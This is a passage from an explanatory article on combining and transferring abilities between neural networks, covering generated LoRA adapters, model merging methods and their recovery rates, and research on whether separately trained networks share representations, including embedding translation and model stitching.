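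Other groups have since extended the idea. *vSFT* (2026) lists generators for code repositories and for the skills of AI agents, and uses one to update an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's conversational feedback. *Internalizer* (2026) applies the method to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. The model with its adapter correctly predicted 84.9% of the tokens in unseen documents of up to 4,096 tokens, when given the correct text before each one. This does not show near-perfect memory of the documents, because much of any text is predictable and the base model without the adapter scored only about 22 points lower.

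### Side effects while the adapter is attached

People usually want to use a new ability alongside the old ones, but freezing the original weights does not protect the old abilities while the adapter is attached. The title of a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, sums up a common view of the trade-off between learning and forgetting. *A Deafening Silence* found that the amount of forgetting depends heavily on the set-up.

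An adapter for one task can make a model worse at another than it would be with no adapter. In Text-to-LoRA, the model averaged 55.8 over nine benchmarks without an adapter, 73.3 with adapters generated from the right task descriptions, and 51.4 with adapters generated from descriptions of other tasks.

Doc-to-LoRA had a larger problem of this kind. The researchers replaced the SQuAD passages with the sentence "You are a useful assistant", which ought to have almost no effect. The model scored 0.201 on the questions with that sentence in its input, but only 0.096 with an adapter generated from the sentence. An adapter trained on the same sentence in the ordinary way scored 0.211, so LoRA itself does not cause the drop. The researchers suspect that the hypernetwork learned to generate adapters suited only to questions about the document, because its training data contained no other questions.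 They suggest adding unrelated questions, which seems sensible, but they did not test this.

### Using several adapters at once

The simplest way to use two adapters is to add both corrections to the same matrix:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

The arithmetic allows this, and the same idea applied to all of a model's weights is the basis of merging. But each adapter learned its correction without the other present. Once both are attached, the first changes the representations that reach the second in later layers, and the second may work poorly on them.

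In the Text-to-LoRA experiments, averaging separately trained adapters gave a score of 60.9 over ten benchmarks, compared with 55.8 for the base model and 66.3 for one adapter trained on all the tasks together. Putting a description of the task in the prompt gave 60.6, so averaging the adapters did no harm overall but was hardly better than prompting.

A more selective approach is to choose or blend adapters from a large pool to suit the task. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) compares several such methods. One of them, LoraHub, tests different blends on a few examples to find the right proportions. When turning structured data into sentences, its word-overlap score was 71.9 in the in-distribution setting and 42.5 in the out-of-distribution one. For translation between English and Spanish, the scores were almost the same (22.7 and 22.8). Blending can work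 well, but the gap on the first task suggests that some of its success comes from having a closely matching adapter in the pool.

All of these tests measure one skill at a time. *Efficient Compositional Multi-tasking for On-device Large Language Models* (Bohdal, Ozay and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks that need two skills in one answer, such as summarising an English conversation in Spanish. Its benchmark has fourteen variants, which combine summarising or replying with translation or a change of tone. It is aimed at phones, which can run only small models (about one to three billion weights) and typically store a separate adapter for each skill.

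The researchers tried eight kinds of merging, from plain averaging to methods that tune the mixture on examples of the combined task, and reported that existing merging strategies fail on this benchmark. Running the adapters one after the other works because the translation adapter gets a finished summary, but the model has to generate text twice. Training a new adapter for each combination also works but requires more storage.

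Part of the explanation may be that these tasks must be done in order, and adding the adapters does not record that order. The combined task is T₂(T₁(x)), where T₁ summarises the text x and T₂ translates the summary. The sum B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ is the same whichever adapter comes first, so it does not specify whether to translate the summary or the conversation.

Bohdal and colleagues propose a remedy that starts from the merged adapters and trains a small number of extra weights on examples of the combined task. They report that it matches or outperforms the slower or larger alternatives. But each combination needs its own extra weights and examples. Twenty skills make 190 pairs, so this would be a laborious way to build up abilities that people can combine freely. The finding may matter less for large models, which the researchers say can follow such combined instructions acceptably without adapters.

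Adding information looks easier than adding skills, at least when a generator has trained for it. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2025), in *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters*, train a generator so that the sum of the adapters for two texts has the same effect as reading both texts. They prove that the error in the model's output is at most

L·η + ε

where η is the difference between the adapter for the joined text and the sum of the two separate adapters, L is how strongly the output reacts to changes in the adapter, and ε is the error that remains even with an adapter made from the joined text. Their training reduces η and ε directly. The sum ignores the order of the texts, which Jukić and colleagues consider an advantage for separate pieces of evidence. They report better results than with the texts in the prompt, especially when there are many of them.

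Doc-to-LoRA also combines adapters, one for each section of a long document. In one test, the model had to recall a four-digit number from a long filler text. Its accuracy stayed close to perfect with up to 40 sections, although the generator had trained on at most eight. This shows that a useful adapter can still work when combined with 39 irrelevant ones. It is weaker evidence that 40 useful adapters can work together, because only one section contained anything to remember. *Latent Merger* (2026) describes another option, merging the compressed codes from which a generator writes its adapters and then writing a single adapter from the result.

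### An adapter fits only its own base model

The matrices A and B are meaningful only in relation to the W they were trained with. A picks out patterns in that base model's representations, and B produces corrections in a form the model's later layers can use. If another model's lists have a different length, the multiplication is impossible. If the lengths match but the models were trained separately, the adapter will run but add only noise, as an edited fact would.

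The same limit applies to the generators. Doc-to-LoRA needs a newly trained hypernetwork for each new base model, which would take another five days on eight processors for a model like Gemma-2-2B. *Internalizer* reduces this training by sharing most of the hypernetwork between base models and refitting only thin input and output layers. In one variant of Doc-to-LoRA, a different model processed the input. When that was an image model, the resulting adapters let a text-only Gemma choose the correct label out of ten for 75% of photographs. But the adapters still worked only with the Gemma model that the generator was trained for.

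Generators offer one way around the problem. *vSFT* points out that people can store a generated adapter as text and turn it into weights only when they need it. A collection of task descriptions and documents would still be usable after a change of base model, provided that someone trained or refitted a generator for the new one. An adapter trained on thousands of examples has no such text to regenerate it from. Its owner has to train it again on the new base model, which requires having kept the examples, or find a way to convert it.

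## Merging: adding and averaging the weights of related models

Merging combines several models into one by arithmetic on their weights. Adding several LoRA corrections to one matrix is a simple case, but developers can also merge models in which fine-tuning changed every weight. The merged model is the same size as each original and needs no further training. If merging lost nothing, separate teams could train specialists at the same time and combine all their abilities within minutes.

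### Arithmetic with task vectors

Let θ_pre be the weights of a base model and θ_ft its weights after fine-tuning. The task vector is the difference between them:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

It has one entry for every weight, so the task vector of a model with 8 billion weights is a list of 8 billion numbers. Given n models fine-tuned from the same base, the merged model is

θ_merged = θ_pre + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

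where each coefficient λ sets how much of that model's change goes in. Plain averaging is the case in which every λ is 1/n. Ilharco and colleagues introduced the general version in 2023 under the name "task arithmetic". A coefficient can also be negative, which, as Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, explain, makes a model forget a behaviour instead of learning it.

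It isn't obvious why adding weights should add abilities. The usual explanation is that a network's output changes roughly in proportion to its weights as long as the changes are small. In that case

f(θ_pre + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ f(θ_pre) + effect of τ₁ + effect of τ₂

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, tested this on SmolLM3-3B, a model with three billion weights, and its specialists in mathematics, programming and following instructions. The approximation held near the base model but became much less accurate as larger coefficients moved the merged model further away. With a coefficient of 0.75 for each specialist, the sum of the specialists' separate effects explained 93.5% of the variation in how the merged model's token probabilities differed from the base model's. With a coefficient of 1.5, the sum explained only 55.7%, and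 the merged model's average test score fell to 22.5, about ten points below the best merge in the study.

Even close to the base model, two task vectors can pull the same weight in opposite directions. Suppose models A and B differ from their base in only three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector of A | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Task vector of B | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.2 |
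| Plain average | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Task arithmetic, both λ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

At weight 2, both models made a large change, but plain averaging leaves almost nothing of either. TIES, a method that Yadav and colleagues published in 2023, tries to avoid this in three steps. It first drops the smallest changes in each task vector, on the assumption that they are mostly noise. Here that removes A's −0.1 and B's 0.2. Next it picks a sign for each weight by comparing the total size of the positive and negative changes. At weight 2 the positive side wins, 0.9 to 0.7, so B's change goes out. Finally it averages what is left. (Some versions divide by the number of all the models, including those whose change was dropped, which would halve every number in the last row.)

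At weight 2, TIES keeps A's change exactly and leaves the merged value further from B's than plain averaging would. Whether this is better than averaging depends on how much each model relies on that weight, which we can't tell from the size of the change.

Fisher merging, an older method by Matena and Raffel, uses that information. If one treats each weight separately and both models as equally important, the merged change is

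(F_A·a + F_B·b) / (F_A + F_B)

where a and b are the two changes and F_A and F_B measure how sensitive each model's output is to the weight. If B were nine times as sensitive as A to weight 2, the result would be (1 × 0.9 + 9 × (−0.7))/10 = −0.54, close to B's value. A complete version would also have to account for how weights interact, which takes a table with as many rows and columns as the model has weights. For three billion weights that is 9 × 10¹⁸ entries.

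Liu and colleagues therefore searched only for a single coefficient for each specialist. Using prompts without answers, they chose the coefficients that minimised the largest mismatch between the merged model and any specialist on that specialist's subject. The search took under two GPU-hours. The coefficients, about 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8, gave an average score of 32.5, compared with 28.2 for plain averaging. Using each specialist only for its own subject would have given 35.7.

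On a second set, with two specialists made from Qwen3-4B, an equal-weight average scored 36.8, while a merge with coefficients of about 0.67 scored 53.3. The specialists scored 52.5 in their own subjects, so the second merge lost nothing, although the specialists were checkpoints from partway through their training. Since two merges of the same models differed by 16.5 points, a bad merging result may be due more to the coefficients than to the models.

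### Why unrelated networks cannot be averaged

All of this assumes that the models come from the same base. If they don't, averaging can destroy everything both networks learned, even if they compute the same function. A small example shows how.

Take a network with one input x and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its input weight and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. The network then multiplies the two outputs by the output weights and adds them. With input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1), it computes |x|, the size of x without its sign:

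- for x = 3, the neurons output 3 and 0, which add up to 3
- for x = −3, they output 0 and 3, which also add up to 3

A second network with input weights (−1, 1) and the same output weights also computes |x| exactly, but with the two neurons in the opposite order. Averaging the two networks gives input weights of (0, 0), so both neurons and the network output 0 for every x.

Training doesn't favour one order over the other. Ten neurons in a layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the layers of a language model have thousands of neurons. Two networks that start from different random numbers will almost certainly end up with different orders, and their functions may also be distributed differently among their neurons. Researchers have tried aligning the neurons of networks with different bases before averaging, which can help with the difference in order.

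Models fine-tuned from the same base model usually avoid the problem because their neurons had already taken on their roles before fine-tuning began. Suppose two networks both start with input weights (1, −1), and fine-tuning on different data moves one to (1.1, −0.9) and the other to (0.9, −1.2). The average is (1, −1.05), which outputs 2 for x = 2 and 2.1 for x = −2, each exactly halfway between the two networks' own outputs. Averaging works here because, in both networks, the first neuron still handles positive inputs and the second still handles negative ones.

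Hitit and colleagues review research showing that models that share part of their training path can often be joined by a straight line in the space of all possible weights, with low error at every point along it. The average of two such models is the midpoint of that line. Researchers say that these models lie in the same basin. But specialist models trained from the same base can leave the basin if they train for long enough, and the further they move, the greater the risk that their average will have high error.

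### Copies that keep averaging

The identical copies in Hinton's forecast are the limiting case, because their weights hardly diverge. In ordinary parallel training, the copies average their updates at every step. This is equivalent to training one model on all their examples, so the averaging loses no abilities. However, exchanging updates that often requires very fast connections between the processors.

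*DiLoCo* ("distributed low-communication" training; Douillard et al., 2023) showed that copies can learn separately for longer. Each copy trains for several hundred steps on its own share of the data. The copies then average the changes to their weights since their common starting point, apply that average with some momentum from earlier rounds, and continue from the new point. Eight copies that communicated only every 500 steps did as well as copies that communicated at every step. Lengthening the separate periods from 50 steps to 1,000 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 2.9%.

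These were small language models, but Charles and colleagues (2025) found in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that the method improved predictably with model size when tuned well. *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025) reduced the peak load on the connections by exchanging only part of the weights at a time.

This is good evidence that averaging can combine what separate copies have learned, but it is an easy case because the copies learn the same task from similar data and return to shared weights before they diverge much. Specialists are typically fine-tuned on different tasks and averaged only once, at the end. As with Hinton's copies, the method doesn't reduce the total calculation.

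### How much of the specialists' gains survives

One can measure a merge of specialists by the share of their improvement it keeps:

recovery = (merged score − base score) ÷ (specialists' score − base score)

where each specialist counts only on the tasks it trained for. A recovery of 0% means that the merged model is no better than the base, and 100% means that it matches every specialist on average.

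Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, measured how much of the specialists' gains merging recovers, using four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. They trained one set of specialists in mathematics, following instructions and querying databases, and another set in three tasks that take many steps of acting and observing: household chores in a text game, online shopping and, again, database queries. They tried several merging methods and settings and reported the best results. On average, merging recovered 96.6% of the gains in the first set and 87.9% in the second, where the specialists' skills overlap more.

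Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, merged five specialists that work with both images and text. The specialists covered scientific reasoning, questions about photographs, reading documents and charts, finding items on a computer screen, and understanding physical surroundings. The base model, Qwen3-VL, has 30 billion weights but uses about three billion for each token. With each specialist given a coefficient of 0.2, the merged model averaged 67.6, compared with 58.1 for the base model and 70.9 for the best specialist in each field. Its score for finding items on a screen rose from 51.3 to 77.0, close to the specialist's 79.7.

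The merged model's average is less impressive next to that of the document specialist, which scored 68.4 across all five fields without any merging. That specialist had already trained on several of the fields before it specialised, so some of the merged model's breadth probably came from that earlier training. The base model could already process images, so the experiment shows merging improving an existing sense, not adding a new one.

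Merging did much worse in a test at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) made six specialists from a further-trained version of Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion weights, using large-scale fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Plain averaging recovered 24% of the specialists' gains, task arithmetic 37% and TIES 42%.

| Study | Specialists | Base model | Recovery |
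|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 3, distinct skills | Qwen3-1.7B | 86% |
| Xie and colleagues | 3, distinct skills | Qwen3-8B | 99% |
| Xie and colleagues | 3, overlapping skills | Qwen3-1.7B | 88% |
| Xie and colleagues | 3, overlapping skills | Ministral-3-3B | 78% |
| Xie and colleagues | 3, overlapping skills | Qwen3-8B | 99% |
| Chang and colleagues | 5, images and text | Qwen3-VL-30B | 74% |
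| Liang and colleagues | 6, images and text | Qwen3.6-35B, further trained | 24–42% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that merging works better in larger models, since recovery averaged 99.0% at 8 billion weights and 87.3% at 1.7 billion. The trend is not smooth. When the merged skills overlapped, the smallest model did better than both the 3-billion and 4-billion models. Size also doesn't guarantee a good merge, since the two largest models in the table have the lowest recovery of all.

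Liang and colleagues think the difference comes from how far the specialists have moved from the base model. Most experiments make specialists by reinforcement learning in a single subject, which tends to keep them close to the base model, while companies often put theirs through several stages of training. To see how this affects merging, the researchers moved the weights gradually from the starting model to each specialist and tested the models along the way. For understanding business content, most of the gain came early. General reasoning and tool use improved little, or even got worse, until the weights had nearly reached the specialist's.

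A plain average of seven models, the starting one and the six specialists, moves only a seventh of the distance from the starting model to any specialist. This fits the results by subject, in which the averaged model kept 74% of the gain in business understanding but scored below the starting model on reasoning and tool use, which are among the abilities people would most like to share.

The recovery figures may be too low. Liang and colleagues used a fixed coefficient of 0.5 for all six specialists in task arithmetic, and Liu and colleagues' results show how much it can help to choose better coefficients. Liang and colleagues also merged more specialists than Xie and colleagues did, so their experiment can't separate the effect of distance from that of the number of specialists.

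Merging can also harm abilities that none of the specialist models were trained for. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, merging lowered scores on such tasks by an average of 2.7 points, while training one model on all the specialists' tasks together lowered them by 1.1 points.

The arithmetic of merging takes minutes on an ordinary processor. Choosing between methods and coefficients takes GPU time, because someone has to run the candidates on test questions. Training the specialists usually takes far more computation than either.

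### What happens as more models are merged

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, made 10,866 merged models to find out how results depend on the size of the model and the number of specialists. They used versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and nine specialists: five in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in program code. Their measure was loss, the error in predicting held-out text, for which lower is better. For a given model size, the average loss after merging k specialists closely followed

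loss = L∞ + A/(k + b)

where L∞ is the level that the loss approaches as k grows, A is the size of the part that merging can still remove, and b is a small correction. Six specialists were enough for 90% of the improvement between one and nine. With all nine, the loss was 42% lower at 32 billion weights than at 0.5 billion, though large models predict text better anyway. Scores on ordinary benchmarks were noisier and levelled off sooner, after about three specialists.

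This shape arises for the same reason as in averaging repeated measurements. Suppose the specialists' changes to a weight have mean μ and variance σ², which measures their spread. The average of k changes also has mean μ, but its variance is only σ²/k. If the loss near the mean is shaped like a bowl with curvature h, this spread adds ½hσ²/k to the expected loss. Merging more specialists shrinks this term towards zero, leaving the loss of the model formed by adding the average task vector to the base model.

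The coefficients in these experiments add up to a fixed total, so each of nine specialists is added at a ninth of its strength. As the number of specialists grows, the merged model keeps what they have in common, but whatever only one of them learned gets weaker, which is a problem for anyone hoping to accumulate abilities by merging. The specialists in this study probably had much in common, since they all trained on solutions written by the same model, DeepSeek-R1. The average loss can therefore fall even if the merged model loses most of any particular specialist's skill.

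Raising the total strength would counteract the dilution but move the merged model further from its base, where the task vectors' effects no longer add together. Merging twenty task vectors at full strength would work only if they were very small or affected largely separate parts of the network.

Hitit and colleagues tested what happens with models that nobody prepared for merging. For each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with three to eight billion weights, they took 12 fine-tuned versions that others had published. They merged random selections of them and compared the results with the base model on 16 benchmarks. The figures for task arithmetic, averaged over the four base models, were:

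| Models merged | Merges that beat the base model | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merging) | 25% | −1.1 points |
| 2 | 49% | 0.0 points |
| 4 | 88% | +0.5 points |
| 12 | 100% | +1.0 points |

Most of the fine-tuned versions were worse than their base model on these general tests, but merging enough of them produced a slightly better model every time. This is useful, but a one-point improvement from 12 models is far less than combining 12 abilities. The benchmarks also test general knowledge and reasoning, so they don't measure how well the merged models kept the special skills of the originals.

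Hitit and colleagues also compared the merged models with the best single version of each base model. They report that task arithmetic usually beats the best single version when it combines at least four versions. Their figures for this comparison are hard to trust. For Qwen3-4B, for example, they report that 75% of the single versions beat the supposed best one.

The more elaborate methods did no better. TIES gained 0.1 points with 12 models. Iso-C, which rescales the combined change so that all its main directions have equal strength, lost 5.4 points. Hitit and colleagues found that Iso-C and another method that did badly moved the weights much further from the base model than task arithmetic did. They suspect this pushed the models out of the basin.

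Yet TIES was the best of the three merging methods in Liang and colleagues' test, so no method is best in every case. The choice also seems to matter less in large models. Wang and colleagues found that loss differed by at most about 2% between four methods when they merged eight specialists with 32 billion weights. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) reports that all the methods it tested performed similarly on versions of Google's PaLM 2 with 64 billion weights, and suggests that plain averaging may be enough for models of that size.

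### Keeping the experts apart

If specialists interfere because they share weights, one remedy is to give each its own. In a mixture of experts, some layers contain several feed-forward parts, called experts, and a small network called a router selects which ones process each token. Developers normally train the experts and the router together. *FlexOlmo* (Shi et al., Allen Institute for AI, 2025) showed that people can train experts separately, on data they don't want to share, and join them afterwards.

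Everyone starts with the same public model. Each data owner adds a new expert next to the public one, freezes the rest of the network and trains only the new expert and its entry in the router. Because every expert learns to work alongside the same frozen model, the experts can be combined into one network without joint training and should work together there. If an owner later withdraws permission, removing their expert takes its contribution out of the model. After ordinary merging, removing a contribution is possible only if someone has kept the task vectors and repeats the merge without that owner's.

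The largest version had 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion were active for each token. Across 31 tasks, combining the public model with the separately trained experts improved results by an average of 41% over the public model alone. The combined model also did 10.1% better than earlier merging methods, and it beat a standard mixture of experts trained with access to all the data and the same compute.

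This is better evidence for accumulating abilities than most merging results, because a new expert doesn't dilute the weights of the old ones. However, each addition makes the model larger, so it needs more memory to run, and gives the router more experts to choose between. The experts also depend on their common starting point as much as adapters and task vectors do, so every contributor has to begin with the same public model.

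## Whether separately trained networks represent the world alike

Models without a common base can exchange internal representations only if something converts one model's into the other's. Yudkowsky was right that such models store even a simple concept in different forms, since the individual numbers in their representations don't correspond. But the relations between representations could still be the same, much as two maps of a city show the same street layout even if one is upside down and drawn to a different scale. If so, a simple conversion might be enough.

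### Comparing neighbours

To test this, researchers run the same inputs through two networks, measure how similar every pair of representations is within each network, and compare the results. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky describes this as measuring "the similarity of similarities".

One standard score is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each input, one takes its k nearest neighbours in each network, counts how many appear on both lists and divides by k. The score is the average over all inputs. Here is an invented example with four words and k = 1:

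| Input | Nearest in network A | Nearest in network B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | wolf | cat | 0 |
| cat | dog | dog | 1 |
| wolf | dog | dog | 1 |
| jellyfish | cat | cat | 1 |

The score is 3/4, or 0.75. Two unrelated networks would score k/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of inputs. Here that average is 1/3.

With k = 2, the score could rise to 1, because wolf and cat may be the dog's two nearest neighbours in both networks even though the networks disagree about which is nearer. The score therefore measures only coarse agreement when k is a large fraction of n.

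Other measures use the whole table of similarities, including those between distant inputs. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) mostly reflects the broadest differences between inputs, while representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether two networks rank all pairs of inputs by similarity in the same order. To compare an image network with a language model, researchers give pictures to the image network and their captions to the language model.

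### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they train on. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In the hypothesis, pictures and texts are the shadows, and a network that gets good enough at predicting them ends up modelling the world that produced them.

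Huh and colleagues give three reasons why larger and more capable networks should become more alike. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks trained on many tasks have fewer ways to differ. A larger network is more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency gets stronger with size.

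They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. It concerns networks that learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together. With enough data, such a network learns representations f for which

f(a) · f(b) ≈ log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs. The ratio is 1 if they occur together only by chance, and 8 if they do so eight times as often. Because pictures and descriptions match one to one in this world, the ratio is the same for two pictures as for their two descriptions. A network trained on pictures and another trained on text would therefore end up with the same similarities.

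Real pictures and texts don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues note that words may not convey what it is like to watch a solar eclipse, and that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that such differences limit how closely two networks can match, but leave open whether this limit matters in practice.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 image networks and found that those that could do more tasks were also more alike. It then compared image networks with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, measuring what fraction of a picture's 10 nearest neighbours in the image network were also among its caption's 10 nearest neighbours in the language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the image networks. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, compared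 with about 0.01 expected by chance, so the networks clearly had something in common, but most of their nearest neighbours were different.

Some critics accept these observations and object only to the philosophical interpretation. *Reality and Practice*, for example, argues that the mathematics concerns relations between data points and doesn't support the Platonic framing. That dispute matters little for sharing abilities, because two networks with matching representations could exchange what they have learned even if both misrepresented the world in the same way.

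### How much of the agreement survives closer tests

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Measures such as CKA give even unrelated networks a positive score, which rises with the number of dimensions in their representations. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs to compare, and deeper networks have more, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

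To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the choice of the best layers. They counted only similarity above a threshold that shuffled data rarely reaches:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, for instance, would shrink to 0.14. Across 204 pairs of networks, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

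*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) disputes the negative half of that conclusion. It shows that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so whether networks converge in their overall arrangement remains an open question.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also challenged the evidence from neighbours. Among only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may just be the least dissimilar picture, and two networks can easily agree on that. Among millions, an image network may find a car in the same pose, while a text network finds a caption about the same model of car. As the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million, the score for k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable when k grew in proportion to the collection, so text and image networks agree on broad categories but not on fine detail.

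They also checked whether stronger language models still match image networks better. Recent models didn't continue the earlier trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge, although the trend partly held on two tests closer to plain text prediction.

Koepke and colleagues tested whether short captions reduce the agreement between image and language networks by leaving out what the picture shows. With longer descriptions, agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words and, measured by RSA, reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two image networks.

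Networks that handle the same kind of data matched each other much more closely, and such pairs kept nearest-neighbour scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections. Six language models also ranked descriptions within a category in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 even between different model families. This is encouraging for transfer between language models, but their training texts overlap so much that the agreement may come more from shared data than from the world the texts describe.

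Phillip Isola, the senior author of the hypothesis, had replied to earlier objections in Quanta Magazine. He acknowledged the issue was far from settled, but found cases of convergence more compelling than cases without it, because scientists look for universals. Alexei Efros, later one of Koepke's co-authors, objected that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design. Isola's position is reasonable for someone seeking a general theory, but the differences matter at least as much when moving an ability from one network to another, because they determine what gets lost.

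Other researchers are more confident that networks converge. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) call the evidence overwhelming, though they see no consensus on what the representations converge to. They propose that networks encode the attributes of objects in a similar linear way. Models of materials provide supporting evidence from outside language and vision. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that researchers mapped the representations of seven independently trained models into one shared space and found the same chemical organisation in all seven.

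### Translating embeddings without matching examples

If two networks arrange the same things in the same way, it should be possible to work out a conversion between them from the arrangement alone. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* with text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers and are used mainly for searching documents. Yudkowsky's two AIs could start from an apple that both had seen, but the translator in this paper, vec2vec, had no such shared example, because the million embeddings it got from each model were of different texts.

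Vec2vec converts an embedding into a common intermediate form, and from there into the other model's form. It has no correct translations to learn from, so the researchers trained it to meet four indirect requirements:

- Another network, which learns to spot translations, should be unable to tell them from genuine embeddings.
- An embedding converted to the common form and back should come out unchanged.
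- So should an embedding translated into the other model's form and back again.
- Two texts should be as similar after translation as before.

To test the result, they translated the embedding of a new text and checked whether the closest genuine embedding in the target model belonged to the same text. The table leaves out pairs among the three models built on BERT, an earlier language model, because their embeddings matched 99–100% of the time on the Wikipedia-based test without translation.

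| Material | Candidates | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-based questions and answers, as in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Wikipedia-based text, to or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The top row is strong evidence that separately trained networks have something in common. Guessing would be right about once in 8,000 tries, and untranslated embeddings did no better. But the method did much worse on specialised text and when one model had also learned from images. It also needed a lot of data. For one pair, accuracy was 92% with a million embeddings from the source model, 81% with 50,000 and only 1% with 10,000. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

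The translations also carried some meaning. Another tool, given only the translated embeddings, recovered information from as many as 80% of 50 company emails, according to an AI judge. The recovered text was rough. For example, an email about an expense report ready for approval became a phrase about an "upcoming expense statement".

Finding the right text is easier than reproducing its embedding. Jha and colleagues measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. Between two models named Granite and GTR, the average was 0.80, and vec2vec still found the right text 99% of the time. For lists of length 1, the distance between the translation and its target is

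√(2 − 2 × 0.80) ≈ 0.63

or almost two thirds of the length of the embedding itself. That is good enough for a search, because the other texts are further away still. A network that has to compute with the translated numbers might not tolerate so large an error.

### From shared neighbours to a working skill

Even a perfect neighbour score doesn't guarantee that a skill will work. Suppose network A represents the numbers one to four at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, while network B has them at 1, 2, 4 and 6. Every number has the same two nearest neighbours in both networks, so the score with k = 2 is 1. But if A adds numbers by adding their positions and receives B's positions, one plus three comes out as 1 + 4 = 5 instead of 4. This skill depends on exact distances, and Gröger and colleagues found no agreement on those between image networks and language models.

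Stitching is a more direct test, because it makes one network compute with the other's representations. The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze two trained networks, f and g.
2. Keep the layers of f up to layer i, and the layers of g after layer j.
3. Put a small trainable map T between them, so that the stitched network computes g₍after j₎( T( f₍up to i₎(x) ) ).
4. Train only T, and compare the stitched network's accuracy with that of g.

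A linear map between two lists of 2,560 numbers has about 6.6 million weights, 0.16% as many as a four-billion-weight model. If a map this small is enough, the two networks must hold much of the same information in similar forms, at least for that task.

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015 and found that early layers of image networks were easier to exchange than later ones. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues joined networks that had the same architecture but different random starting weights. A single linear map with an added constant matched their representations surprisingly well. A linear map can reorder neurons, so the difference in neuron order that ruins averaging does little to hinder stitching.

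Traft (2026) attempted much harder connections in *Bridging Large Gaps in Neural Network Representations with Model Stitching*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper. Traft joined very low layers to very high ones, and layers from different architectures. One network combined lower layers from ResNet-50, which processes images with small sliding filters, with upper layers from Swin-Tiny, an image transformer. It was nearly as accurate as the original networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

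This required three changes to the usual method. Traft resized the grid of image positions to fit the receiving network, replaced the simple map with a non-linear one, and gave it a narrow middle to save computation. The result shows that parts of very different networks can work together without retraining, but it is weaker evidence that they represent images alike. A map from a very low layer to a very high one has to make up for the layers in between, so it must do some of the recognition itself.

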